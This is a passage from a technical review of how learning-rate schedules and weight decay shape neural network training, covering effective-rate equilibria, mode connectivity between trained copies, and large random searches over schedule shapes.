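In a fully normalised network the loss does not change when the weights grow or shrink along their own direction, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras's theorem, each gradient step therefore makes the weights longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. In a continuous-time approximation of SGD, the squared length G = ‖w‖² changes per step by

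−2ηλG + η²σ²/G

where σ² is the variance of the batch gradients for weights of length 1. The two terms balance when the effective rate is

η/G = √(2ηλ) / σ

The initial weights do not appear in this formula. The learning rate and the weight decay appear only as their product, ηλ, which Li, Lyu and Arora call the intrinsic learning rate. Doubling one and halving the other changes the length of the weight vector but not, in the long run, how fast its direction changes.

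To see how long the start matters, let γ = (G/η)², which is large when the effective rate is small. If σ² stays roughly constant, as Li, Lyu and Arora found in their experiments, then after t steps

γ(t) = e^(−4ηλt) γ(0) + (σ²/2ηλ)(1 − e^(−4ηλt))

Only the first term still depends on the start, and it fades over on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a common setting for CIFAR-10, this is 20,000 steps, or about 51 epochs with 50,000 training images and a batch size of 128.

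With σ = 1, the equilibrium effective rate is 0.01. Suppose one run starts at an effective rate of 0.1 and another at 0.001. After 20,000 steps the first is at 0.0101 and the second at 0.0060, so a hundredfold difference has shrunk to a factor of 1.7. After 40,000 steps the two differ by less than 2%. Most of the delay comes from the run that started at 0.001, because its weights have a large norm that weight decay must first shrink.

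Lowering the learning rate proportionally lengthens the time to reach equilibrium. At a rate of 0.01, 1/(ηλ) is 200,000 steps, or about 512 epochs, which is longer than most CIFAR-10 runs. Momentum of 0.9 acts roughly like a learning rate ten times as large and would cut both times tenfold. With or without momentum, the first stage of a typical step schedule is much more likely to reach equilibrium than the last.

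Li, Lyu and Arora use the same balance to explain why test error often falls suddenly when the learning rate drops, then slowly rises. Dividing η by ten immediately divides the effective rate by ten, because the length of the weights has not yet changed. The weights then shrink, and the effective rate rises until it is about 3.2 (√10) times lower than before the drop.

### Evidence for an equilibrium in behaviour

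So far the argument covers only the length of the weights and the effective learning rate, and two runs could agree on both and still classify images differently. In their Fast Equilibrium Conjecture, Li, Lyu and Arora propose that the network's behaviour also reaches an equilibrium. If a run is repeated many times with fresh batch noise, the distribution of the network's outputs on a given input should no longer depend on the initial weights or any earlier schedule after a time of order 1/(ηλ). In a stronger form of the conjecture, the distributions stay equal if the runs then continue under a common schedule.

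Their most detailed test used a four-layer network on handwritten digits and compared three schedules. One kept the learning rate and weight decay constant. Another started with four times the learning rate and halved it every 40 epochs, and the third did the same with the weight decay. From epoch 81 to epoch 120, the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, was the same in all three. The training and test errors, averaged over 500 runs per schedule, also became the same. At epoch 121 they lowered the learning rate and turned off weight decay, and the error curves still coincided. They also compared how often each schedule's runs assigned each class to each test image. The measured difference between these frequencies kept shrinking as they added runs, as expected if the underlying distributions are equal and the difference is only sampling error.

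Five runs of a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 each followed a randomly chosen schedule of learning rate and weight decay for 500 epochs, then all switched to the same settings. Their accuracy, weight norm and effective learning rate converged. After a final drop in the learning rate at epoch 1,000, all five reached about 95% test accuracy. The same happened with a VGG network, and with the ResNet on CIFAR-100.

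To check the time scale, they brought VGG networks to equilibrium at several intrinsic rates, then divided η by ten and multiplied λ by ten. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged but cuts the effective rate tenfold. The networks recovered in a number of steps nearly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

The conjecture also predicts that a large early rate is unnecessary if training lasts long enough. Li, Lyu and Arora started a ResNet at 0.001 instead of 0.1, changed nothing else, trained it for 5,000 epochs and then lowered the rate further. The network matched the accuracy of the standard schedule but took ten times as many epochs. They argue that the large early rate saves time by bringing the network close to equilibrium faster. But Iyer and colleagues found that even very long training at 0.001 did not match schedules that began at 0.1. The final drop may explain part of the disagreement, because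 batch noise at a constant rate keeps a network's accuracy below what it reaches after a drop.

The evidence for the conjecture is strongest for small image classifiers with every layer normalised and a fixed output layer. Li, Lyu and Arora note that the conjecture fails for some starting points, such as one where all the neurons are inactive. The conjecture also requires batch noise. With full batches and weight decay, the gradient almost vanishes once the network fits the data, but the decay keeps shrinking the weights. This raises the effective learning rate until the steps become unstable and the loss jumps. In their two-variable example, this process amplified a tiny difference between two starting points. When they trained a ResNet on 1,000 images with full batches, the loss swung between zero and high values until they turned off weight decay.

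### What the equilibrium does not settle

Once training reaches this kind of equilibrium, the history before it no longer affects the final network, but the settings under which training reached it still do. Li, Lyu and Arora found that reaching equilibrium at a smaller intrinsic rate gave higher test accuracy after the final drop. The last stage of a step schedule is usually too short to reach a new equilibrium. They therefore conclude that the intrinsic rate in the second-to-last stage determines the accuracy, and that earlier stages make no difference if this stage lasts long enough to reach equilibrium.

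Two particular runs can also disagree even when the distributions are equal. Suppose that 70% of the runs under each schedule classify a certain photograph as a cat and 30% as a dog. A run from one schedule will then disagree with a run from the other 42% of the time. A post about the work on the blog Off the Convex Path describes the probability of disagreement as almost zero, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports, because it only compared frequencies over 500 runs. The results support the claim that neither schedule is worse on average, but a single pair of networks can still differ as much as two networks trained on the same schedule with different seeds.

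The weights themselves keep a trace of the start. Averaging the weights of two networks from different epochs of the same run raised test accuracy by about two points, even when the run was ten times longer than usual. Earlier studies had found no gain from averaging networks that started from different initial weights. If SGD had lost all trace of its start in weight space, averaging would have the same effect on both kinds of pair. Li, Lyu and Arora also found that the distance between the weights at two epochs kept growing with the time between them. Two runs can therefore behave alike on average but lie in different basins. Experiments on copies of one network, described in the next section, suggest that early training determines the basin.

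### A shared late schedule in language-model training

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, tested how early differences fade in language models. Their mixture-of-experts model used only 110 million of its 4.7 billion weights for each word fragment, and they trained it on 128 billion fragments. In place of weight decay they used weight normalisation, which rescales each block of weights to a fixed length after every step, so the learning rate alone sets the effective rate. Their optimiser was Muon, whose steps have nearly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, so the effective rate is η/‖w‖ rather than η/‖w‖².

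Under the same cosine schedule, weight decay gave a final training loss of 1.753 and weight normalisation 1.740. When the weight lengths from each step of the weight-decay run were imposed on the run with weight normalisation, the final losses differed by less than 0.0002. This confirmed that the effective learning rate, which depends on weight length, matters more than the nominal one. Two runs with the same nominal schedule can therefore differ in loss because their weights have different lengths.

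Yu and colleagues tested which part of a schedule matters by comparing two schedules with the same warmup, highest and lowest rates, and sum of learning rates, which differed only in the shape of the decay. The final training losses differed by about 0.005. The two learning-rate curves cross at about steps 4,300 and 16,200 of 32,000, which divides training into three stages. Swapping the early or middle stage between the schedules hardly changed the final loss, but swapping the last stage, which covers half the run, closed about 90% of the gap. For this pair, sharing a schedule for the second half of the run removed nearly all the effect of the earlier differences on the loss.

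A second experiment used six schedules whose final training losses were 0.005 to 0.018 above that of the best schedule. Yu and colleagues kept the first 70% of each, rescaled to preserve the sum of learning rates, and replaced the rest with the last 30% of the best schedule. This closed 42% to 83% of each gap in training loss. Cosine decay's gap shrank by the smallest percentage, from 0.0096 to 0.0055. The remaining gaps, 0.001 to 0.007, show how much the early parts still mattered at the end. The percentages do not measure how fast early differences fade, because each schedule also received a better ending.

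To explain the fading, Yu and colleagues model the alignment m, the cosine of the angle between the current weights and the best possible direction. A step adds to the alignment in proportion to the learning rate, and the rescaling that follows removes some of it in proportion to the square:

dm/dt = aη − cη²m

Here a measures how well the steps point towards the best direction, and c is half the squared length of an update (before the learning rate multiplies it) relative to the weights. Suppose two runs share a schedule from step s to the end, and that a and c are the same for both. The first term cancels when one subtracts the equations, and the difference in alignment Δm obeys

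Δm(end) = exp(−c ∫ η² dt) · Δm(s)

where the integral runs over the shared part. This is the same kind of sum of squared rates as in the first clock of Das and colleagues, again counted only after the difference arose. The difference never changes sign and shrinks faster when the late learning rates are larger.

Yu and colleagues offer the formula as a qualitative explanation, and it can't be more than that. They measured c at about 15.6. With their best schedule, which peaks at 0.00195, the integral over the last 30% of training is about 0.0001, so the exponential is 0.998. The shared ending would therefore remove only 0.2% of a difference in alignment. Even the entire decay, from the peak to the end, would remove only about a fifth.

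Something else must therefore explain why swapping the early and middle stages made so little difference to the loss. Part of the loss may depend on the current learning rate rather than on earlier training, like the extra loss from the swings at the edge of stability. If batch noise adds to the loss of language models in a similar way, runs with the same late schedule would have the same extra loss at each step, and it would disappear from all of them at the end, even if their weights remained far apart.

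## Copies of one network separated by a tiny change

Two copies of a network trained with different learning-rate schedules separate at the first step where their rates differ. If one copy takes that step at a rate of 0.002 and the other at 0.001, their weights then differ by 0.001 times the gradient. When the gradient is a tenth as long as the weight vector, this gap is 0.01% of the weight vector's length. Researchers have measured how small a gap can send two copies into different basins, and how far into training this can still happen.

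### Copies that see different batches

Frankle and colleagues devised the basic test, usually called a spawning experiment. They train a network for k steps, copy it, and finish training both copies on the same schedule but with different data orders and image distortions. If there is no barrier between the finished copies, the network counts as stable from step k.

When Frankle and colleagues copied the network before training began, the error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. For the other networks, sharing initial weights was not enough to keep two runs in one basin. The barrier shrank as they made the copies later, and it was gone for copies made after an early point in training. The table also shows when networks became stable after pruning, which removed most of their weights.

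| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training | Stable from, if pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | the start | 0% | the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (about epoch 3) | 1.5% | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (about epoch 5) | 3% | step 500 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | epoch 6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | epoch 5 |

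These figures are for test error. Measured by training error, the full ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any copying time tested.

Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying ResNet-20 and VGG-16, so that every copy trained for the full number of steps. The barriers were the same as before, so they depend on the state of the network when it was copied. But both copies followed the restarted schedule, so the test does not show whether a copy on the restarted schedule would have stayed connected to one on the original schedule.

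Among the pruned networks, a barrier between two copies went with lower accuracy, though for full networks a barrier does not mean that either copy is worse. A pruned ResNet-20 trained from its initial weights at a rate of 0.1 was unstable and reached about 88.5% accuracy, 3.2 points below the full network's 91.7%. At a rate of 0.01, or at 0.03 with a warmup of 30,000 steps, the pruned networks were stable from the start and matched full networks trained the same way, but the full networks did worse at these rates than at 0.1. The pruned ResNet-20 reached only about 89.0% at 0.01.

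### A change to a single weight

Copies that see different batches receive a new disturbance at every step. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead used a single disturbance at one point in training. Both copies had the same initial weights, batches and image distortions, and the computer's arithmetic was set to be repeatable, so without the disturbance they finished identical.

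They disturbed one copy with either an extra step along the gradient of a random batch, rescaled to a chosen length, or random noise in all directions. The extra step closely resembles a change of learning rate, which lengthens or shortens a step along a batch gradient. The main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the learning rate warming up over the first 2% of training and then decaying linearly.

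At the start of training, disturbing the weights by 0.01% of their size reliably produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied the smallest disturbance to fewer and fewer weights. Changing a single weight by about a ten-thousandth of its typical initial size was still enough, even though this is smaller than the rounding differences between ordinary computer runs.

The same disturbances had much less effect at step 125 of 25,000, 0.5% of the way through training, when the learning rate had reached only a quarter of its peak. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial weights' size produced any barrier. So this network was most sensitive during the learning-rate warmup.

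The standard theory of small disturbances does not explain how the copies separate. In that theory, each step multiplies the difference between two runs by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss, so the difference can grow exponentially. If it grew by 1% per step, it would be 10,000 times larger after about 930 steps, and a disturbance a thousand times smaller would leave the runs a thousand times closer at every step. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance and the barrier did not grow exponentially, and that disturbances of different sizes led to nearly indistinguishable curves. They do not have a replacement for the theory.

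This suggests that a very small change in learning rate during the first few steps separates two runs about as thoroughly as a large one, though not that either run will be worse. Test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% across all the settings tested for ResNet-20.

### Reordering the neurons does not help

The two copies could have learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this by reordering the neurons with the weight-matching algorithm from *Git Re-Basin*, which did not lower the barriers at all. The algorithm does not always find the best order, so a better match could still exist. But it does lower barriers somewhat between networks that started from different random weights, so its failure here is some evidence that the copies differ in more than the order of their neurons.

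Copies with larger barriers between them also had less similar activations in the last block of layers, as measured by an angle based on CKA. Reordered neurons cannot explain this difference, because CKA ignores the order of neurons. Averaging the outputs of the two ResNet copies gave better accuracy when their activations were less similar, as one would expect if they made different mistakes. Copies with no barrier between them still had slightly different activations.

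*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on how networks work internally, describes a stronger interpretation by Lubana and colleagues, who conjectured that if a barrier remains on the straight line between two networks after the best reordering, the networks must work by different mechanisms. The conjecture can hold only if one also allows for rescaling between layers, because in the two-weight network a high barrier separates minima that compute the same function in the same way.

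### How the learning rate affects sensitivity

In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues asked which features of training make copies separate. They started with very simple networks and trained pairs of them from the same initial weights with different batch orders. The table shows the barrier in test error on handwritten digits, in percentage points.

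| Network | Optimiser | Learning rate | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four linear layers | SGD | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Four linear layers | Adam | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Four linear layers | Adam | 0.005 | 47.74 |
| One hidden ReLU layer | SGD | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| One hidden ReLU layer | Adam | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| One hidden ReLU layer | Adam | 0.005 | 2.86 |
| One hidden ReLU layer | Adam, 10-epoch warmup | 0.005 | 0.23 |

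A fivefold increase in Adam's learning rate was enough to separate the copies, and a warmup over 5% of training removed most of that separation. In the linear networks, the barrier is probably a poor guide to what the copies learned. These networks can compute only linear functions whatever their weights, and every copy in the table's first three rows exceeded 90% test accuracy. The copies may have found similar functions and divided them differently among the four layers.

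Kwok and colleagues also found that ResNet-20 became more stable when they extended warmup from 2% to 20% of training. A wider network with fewer layers was more stable still, and adding the long warmup helped further. Even with both changes, a disturbance at the very start of training produced a barrier between the copies.

The evidence on batch size and weight decay is contradictory. In the main text, Kwok and colleagues write that quadrupling the batch size made training more stable and that weight decay made it less stable, but their appendix gives the opposite result for both. Altıntaş and colleagues saw no significant effect from batch size, weight decay or a cosine schedule in their simple networks. Among these training settings, the two papers clearly agree only on the effect of warmup.

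In all these tests, both copies used the same learning rate, so the results show how the rate affects a network's sensitivity to other changes, but not whether two different rates lead to different basins.

### Fine-tuning

An already trained network is usually much less sensitive to tiny changes. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared pairs of image classifiers that started from the same pre-trained weights with pairs that started from the same random weights. Large barriers appeared only between classifiers that shared random starting weights, and these barriers were only slightly smaller than those between networks with different random starts.

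Kwok and colleagues found the same when they trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Disturbances of up to 1% of the initial weights' size, applied almost at the start of fine-tuning, produced no measurable barrier, but the weights still moved apart. The final distance between the copies hardly depended on the size of the disturbance. It was 39.4 after the smallest disturbance and 40.4 after one a thousand times as large.

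Longer pre-training did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, on five language tasks. On two of them, which both ask whether one text answers or follows from another, the most heavily pre-trained version had the largest barriers. They suspect that it had overfitted its pre-training data, because it was less accurate on those tasks before fine-tuning, but all three versions were close to guessing at that point. After fine-tuning on the larger of the two tasks, the most heavily pre-trained version was the most accurate, at 91% against 84% for the least pre-trained.

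They repeated the test by fine-tuning OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They started from versions that had been pre-trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (word fragments). Barriers were again higher for versions with more pre-training, and for disturbances that were larger or came earlier in fine-tuning. The effect of pre-training is consistent with the account by Rofin and colleagues, in which decaying the learning rate at the end of pre-training leaves a model in a sharper region.

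Language models can also stay connected under different training methods. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights, and with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. On the straight line between the two resulting sets of weights, accuracy stayed near or above the average expected from the endpoints. The test used only three points between the endpoints, so it could have missed a narrow barrier.

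### Connected by a curve

Two networks with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a low-loss path that bends. The usual way to look for one is to join networks A and B by two straight segments that meet at a point θ, then adjust θ to minimise the average loss along the path. In the two-weight network, a single bend at (0.54, 0.54) cuts the highest loss between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) from about 300 to 0.26, and more bends would lower it further.

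In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) used this method on networks trained in different ways. Their reference was a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.05, divided by five at epochs 60, 120 and 160. They compared it with six variants, including one that differed only in that its learning rate fell linearly. Within a few epochs of adjusting the bend, they found a path from the reference to each variant along which every network classified new images almost as well as the two at the ends.

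They do not say whether any of the pairs shared initial weights or batch order. One pair cannot have started from identical weights, because they drew one network's initial weights with a larger variance, but the pair with different schedules might have. The reported curves also do not show that there was a barrier on the straight line between those last two networks.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that the training script released with the original work on the method (Garipov and colleagues, 2018) uses the same seed unless the user changes it, so two supposedly independent networks start from the same weights. When Tian and colleagues trained a pair this way, the cosine similarity of the weights was between 0.45 and 0.98 in every layer. With different seeds, it was never above 0.08, and the method failed to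 join the networks. The training loss on its best path exceeded 1.15, about half that of an untrained network. If Gotmare and colleagues used this script without changing the seed, their two schedules started from the same weights, and the curve between the resulting networks is a less general result than it first appeared.

### New paths between independent networks

Tian and colleagues found another way to join independent networks. Their algorithm moves a few layers of one network slightly towards the other, then rescales the weights because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. It then trains the network for some steps to bring the loss back down. The algorithm repeats this thousands of times, moving more layers at each stage, to trace a path from one network to the other. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training loss stayed below 0.04 along the path, and below 0.006 after more tuning.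 An older method left peaks of 0.5 to 1.6 on four attempts with a similar network. However, the test loss rose along the ResNet-18 path, so the networks in between fit the training images but did worse on new ones than the two original networks.

The algorithm also joined networks trained at different learning rates. In one case, the first network had trained at a peak rate of 0.1 and the second at 0.2 with five times the weight decay. Stronger weight decay leaves smaller weights, so the path began by shrinking the first network's weights to the scale of the second's. Tian and colleagues suggest that all the solutions SGD finds may belong to one connected region of low loss, whatever the seed or training settings, though no theory supports this for modern networks.

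In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the approach to an image generator and a model that matches images with captions. For each, they joined two networks trained from different seeds. They had to change the order in which layers moved and use Adam instead of SGD to bring the loss back down.

If the suggestion is right, two schedules never lead to minima that are fully cut off from each other. Calling the minima "different" then means that the loss rises along the straight line between them, so averaging the two networks does not work. Finding the curved paths between them also takes far more computation than training. For ResNet-18, Tian and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 3,584 passes over the training set, compared with 30 to train the network.

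### Why training does not follow the curve

Ordinary training does not drift from one end of such a path to the other, even though the loss along it is low. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* explains this by the curvature of the loss around the path. Consider a valley whose floor runs along y and whose walls have curvature g(y):

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

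Batch noise of strength T keeps the weights jittering between the walls, with an average x² of T/g(y). Although the floor is perfectly level, the average force along it is proportional to

−T g′(y) / g(y)

and this pushes the weights towards the part of the valley where the walls are less steep. To a first approximation, T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

The experiments trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and connected them with curved paths. In the middle of a path, the loss was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature was much higher. When SGD started partway along a path and was constrained to stay on it, it moved back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. It moved faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Without the constraint, SGD left the path in other directions, so the experiment isolates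 the push along the path but does not reproduce ordinary training.

A rise in curvature can separate two copies even when there is no loss barrier between them. In networks that shared their first few epochs, the rise in curvature still appeared at copying times too late for a loss barrier to form. The points in training listed in Frankle and colleagues' table may therefore be too early as estimates of when two runs stop being separate.

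### Runs that differ only in their schedule

None of these experiments measures the barrier between two runs that start from the same random weights and get the same batches but follow different schedules. Studies of this kind seem to be very rare. There would probably be a barrier between two such runs, because changing a single weight can produce one, and schedules that differ in their first few steps displace many more weights. That barrier would not show that the schedules have different tendencies. To learn more, one would have to compare it with the barrier from a one-weight change, or let the schedules differ only after the network has become stable. Frankle and colleagues proposed the second option in 2020 as a use for their method.

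The closest published experiments start several training runs from one partly trained network. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an image classifier checkpoint at different small learning rates. The copies ended in the same basin if the checkpoint had been trained at a rate just above the convergence threshold, but were separated by barriers in training error if that rate had been higher.

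In *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet for 100,000 steps. They branched off the run at steps 75,000 and 85,000, each time taking nine gradient steps on the same fixed batch. Both branches ended in the same basin for that batch. The loss on other batches rose sharply, but by the same straight-line test the branches also stayed in the basin of the main run. Nine steps are too few to represent a different schedule, but the result suggests that a run is hard to move out of its basin late in training.

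They also use a quadratic model to explain what lowering the learning rate does at that stage. In this model, a constant learning rate η keeps the weights circling the minimum at a distance proportional to √η. The weights from two widely separated steps lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the minimum, so their average is closer to it by a factor of √2. A run at half the learning rate would circle at that same distance. On ImageNet, they confirmed that averaging the weights of a run is equivalent to branching off with a suitable decaying schedule. Late in training, then, a lower rate mostly moves the network closer to the minimum of the basin it is already in.

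A network that is stable to a change of batch order can still be affected by a later rise in the learning rate. In the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, VGG-16 becomes stable in this way after about three epochs. Gotmare and colleagues trained VGG-16 with warm restarts, a schedule that repeatedly decays the learning rate almost to zero and then returns it to 0.05. They compared checkpoints from just before the restarts at epochs 30, 70 and 150. On the straight line from either earlier checkpoint to the last one, the training loss rose far above its value at the ends. In a run that only lowered the learning rate, the loss fell almost steadily along the lines between checkpoints.

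Gotmare and colleagues mapped the loss on a plane through the checkpoints at epochs 70 and 150 and the bend of the curve joining them. The two checkpoints did not appear to lie in separate basins, and neither was strictly a minimum, so the researchers did not conclude that the run had escaped from one minimum to another.

Recent work on language models either keeps the schedule fixed or does not measure barriers. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) branches runs from a partly trained model and changes only the order of the remaining data, keeping the learning rates identical in every branch. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varies the length of the learning-rate decay after a shared checkpoint, but compares the results by final loss. It repeats only six of the settings with different data or a different data order,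 all from one checkpoint, so it does not treat small differences in loss between neighbouring decay lengths as evidence that one is better.

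## A search over thousands of schedules: how much the shape changes the final loss

Most studies rank schedules by final loss and don't examine which basin a run ends in. Naganuma and colleagues did this on a very large scale, drawing schedule shapes at random from eight families. They believe theirs is the most comprehensive search for good shapes so far.

| Family | Adjustable numbers | Shape |
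|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | warmup, then a constant rate |
| Cosine | 1 | warmup, then cosine decay to zero |
| Generalised cosine | 2 | the same, with the cosine curve raised to a power between 0 and 2 |
| Square-root decay | 2 | warmup, then a square-root curve |
| Generalised Rex | 2 | warmup, then a decay curve known as REX with one free parameter |
| Two-Point Linear | 5 | warmup, then straight segments |
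| Two-Point Spline | 5 | warmup, then a smooth curve |
| Smooth Non-Monotonic | 7 | a smooth curve that may start and end at any height |

The researchers used two small networks, both trained with AdamW and, by default, no weight decay. One was an image classifier with two convolutional layers and about 600,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The other was a small transformer that predicts the next token on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On CIFAR-10 they drew 3,600 shapes per family and tried each with 16 base rates between 0.001 and 0.1, each 36% above the one before. They scored each schedule by its median over ten seeds, then reran the best ones with a hundred seeds. The first round on CIFAR-10 took about 4.6 million training runs. The transformer search used fewer shapes and seeds. Both searches covered only schedules fixed in advance, although engineers sometimes change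 the schedule in the middle of a large run.

Each shape needs its own base rate for the comparison to be fair. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) shows why, using a bound on the final loss for convex problems. By that bound, the best base rate for a cosine schedule is about twice the best one for warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant for most of training and lowers it only near the end. The factor of two makes sense because, at the same peak, the learning rates in a warmup-stable-decay schedule can add up to almost twice as much. Ignoring warmup, a cosine schedule averages half its peak, while a schedule that holds its peak for 80% of the run and then falls linearly to zero averages 90%.

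The search uses many seeds because rankings from single runs are unreliable. Naganuma and colleagues picked the 100 best CIFAR-10 schedules by the median of 100 seeds. When they ranked all the schedules again with one new seed each, 41 of those 100 dropped out of the top 100. With ten new seeds 25 dropped out, and even with a hundred, 17 did.

### Results on images and text

The base rate was the best predictor of how well a schedule did. Once a schedule had both a warmup and a decay, its family mattered much less. Naganuma and colleagues conclude that, for every family except the constant one, spare computing time is better spent tuning the base rate than refining the shape.

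The shape still made a measurable difference. On CIFAR-10, the best schedules from four of the more flexible families reached median training errors of 0.063 to 0.064, and the best cosine schedule reached 0.092. Training error is the share of training images that the network misclassifies, so the gap is about 3 images in every 100. Generalised cosine, which adds one adjustable number to the cosine schedule, was among the four, so that one number gave most of the benefit.

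Plain cosine may do worse than generalised cosine partly because its learning rate is below a tenth of the peak for the final fifth of the decay, when the weights hardly move. Ending the decay at a rate above zero closed most of the gap on CIFAR-10 but brought no gain on text.

For text, the measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 27 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The transformer's vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 10,000. The best flexible schedules reached 26.6 to 26.7 and the best cosine schedule reached 27.2, a difference of about 0.02 in the loss.

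Others have found differences of similar size with larger models. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) fits a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its schedule, then searches for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. In real training, the resulting schedules reached a final loss more than 0.02 lower than the cosine schedule did. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the final losses differed by 0.005 to 0.018 between schedules.

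The text results are noisier than the image results. Some runs with near-optimal schedules became unstable and ended at very high perplexities. Such failures barely affect the median as long as they are a minority, so the schedule with the best median could still fail occasionally. Someone who can do only one large run might prefer a schedule with a slightly worse median that never fails.

#### Warmup and decay without being asked for

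Seven of the eight families have warmup built in, so their results can't show whether warmup is needed. The Smooth Non-Monotonic family requires neither warmup nor decay, but its best schedules had both. Across the families, warmup took 10% to 30% of training on the two tasks, and decay took the rest. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that a search like theirs could have found both practices much earlier.

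The most flexible family did not produce the best schedules overall, probably because the random search missed its best ones. Few random curves both start and end near zero, so few of the 3,600 draws were any good. Changing a single number in this family's best CIFAR-10 schedule could still clearly improve it, while the same check on the best Two-Point Spline schedule found almost no improvement. Drawing ten times as many schedules narrowed the gap to the other families but did not close it.

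#### Weight decay changes the best shape

Naganuma and colleagues repeated the search at four strengths of weight decay, then ran the winning shape from each search at the other three strengths. With stronger weight decay, the best schedules kept the learning rate high for longer before lowering it. The table shows two of the four strengths.

| Weight decay during the search | CIFAR-10 error, run at 0 | CIFAR-10 error, run at 0.01 | Perplexity, run at 0 | Perplexity, run at 0.01 |
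|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.532 | 26.75 | 122 |
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.406 | 27.8 | 69 |

The shapes found at weight decays of 0 and 0.01 each did much worse at the other setting than the shape found there. All the scores at 0.01 are poor, as expected, because weight decay works against fitting the training data. AdamW's two momentum settings mattered far less. Only the lowest β₁, 0.8, gave convincing evidence of a different best shape, and only on text.

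In recent theory, too, several shapes can do about equally well. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) derives bounds on the final loss after T steps. The bounds for linear decay, cosine and warmup-stable-decay all have the best order, 1/√T, while the bound for a constant rate is larger by a factor of order √ln T. In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), the best shape depends on how hard the task is, but other shapes can match how quickly its loss falls as training gets longer. Cosine does not always match it, and in one simulated task its loss fell more slowly than that of a schedule with a sufficiently fast power-law decay.

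### A regression problem with a known best schedule

A random search might miss the best schedules altogether. To check, Naganuma and colleagues ran it on a linear regression problem with 500 data points and 1,000 steps of SGD, for which they could compute the best schedule directly. In this problem the average loss follows a formula. Let pₖ be the average squared error along direction k, λₖ the curvature in that direction, η the learning rate at the current step and b the share of the data in each batch. One step changes pₖ to

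(1 − ηλₖ)² pₖ + 2η²λₖ(1/b − 1) L

where L is the current average loss. The first term is the familiar shrinking of the error on a quadratic, and the second is the error that batch noise adds. Applying the formula 1,000 times gives the final loss as a function of the 1,000 learning rates. Naganuma and colleagues minimised it by gradient descent on the learning rates themselves, each free to take any value.

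The resulting schedule has no warmup. It stays high and nearly flat for most of training, then falls sharply at the end. Good schedules in this problem run very close to the stability limit and sometimes briefly above it. This can help, for example, on a quadratic with curvatures 2 and 0.1, starting with an error of 1 in both directions and taking ten steps with exact gradients. Constant rates are stable below 1, and the best of them, about 0.83, leaves a loss of 0.0091. Nine steps at 1.05 followed by one at 0.5 leave a loss of 0.0061. The large steps more than double the error in the steep direction but reduce the error in the shallow direction faster, and the last step removes the steep error completely.

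With exact gradients, the small steps could come anywhere in the sequence, but batch noise makes it best to leave them until last.

At first, the best schedules from the search had lower average losses than the computed optimum, which is impossible if both averages are accurate. When Naganuma and colleagues reran the schedules with more seeds, the average losses of the search's best schedules rose, and the computed schedule was better than all of them. The researchers suspect selection bias. If 3,600 equally good schedules are each scored with some random error, the best score will be about 3.6 standard errors too good. A few runs in this problem also end with very large losses, which makes the averages hard to estimate.

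The winning schedules came close to the optimum and shared its main features, very little warmup and a decay to near zero. The best Smooth Non-Monotonic schedule from the search had a loss 0.000085 above the optimum. Naganuma and colleagues got within 0.00002 by fitting a curve from the same family directly to the optimal schedule, so most of the gap came from the random search rather than the family.

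The regression problem also shows that schedules can differ in final loss without leading to different minima. Its loss has positive curvature in every direction that affects the predictions, so every schedule that converges reaches zero loss. The final losses differ only because training stops after 1,000 steps. In the direction with the smallest curvature, about 0.004, two thirds of the error remains after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

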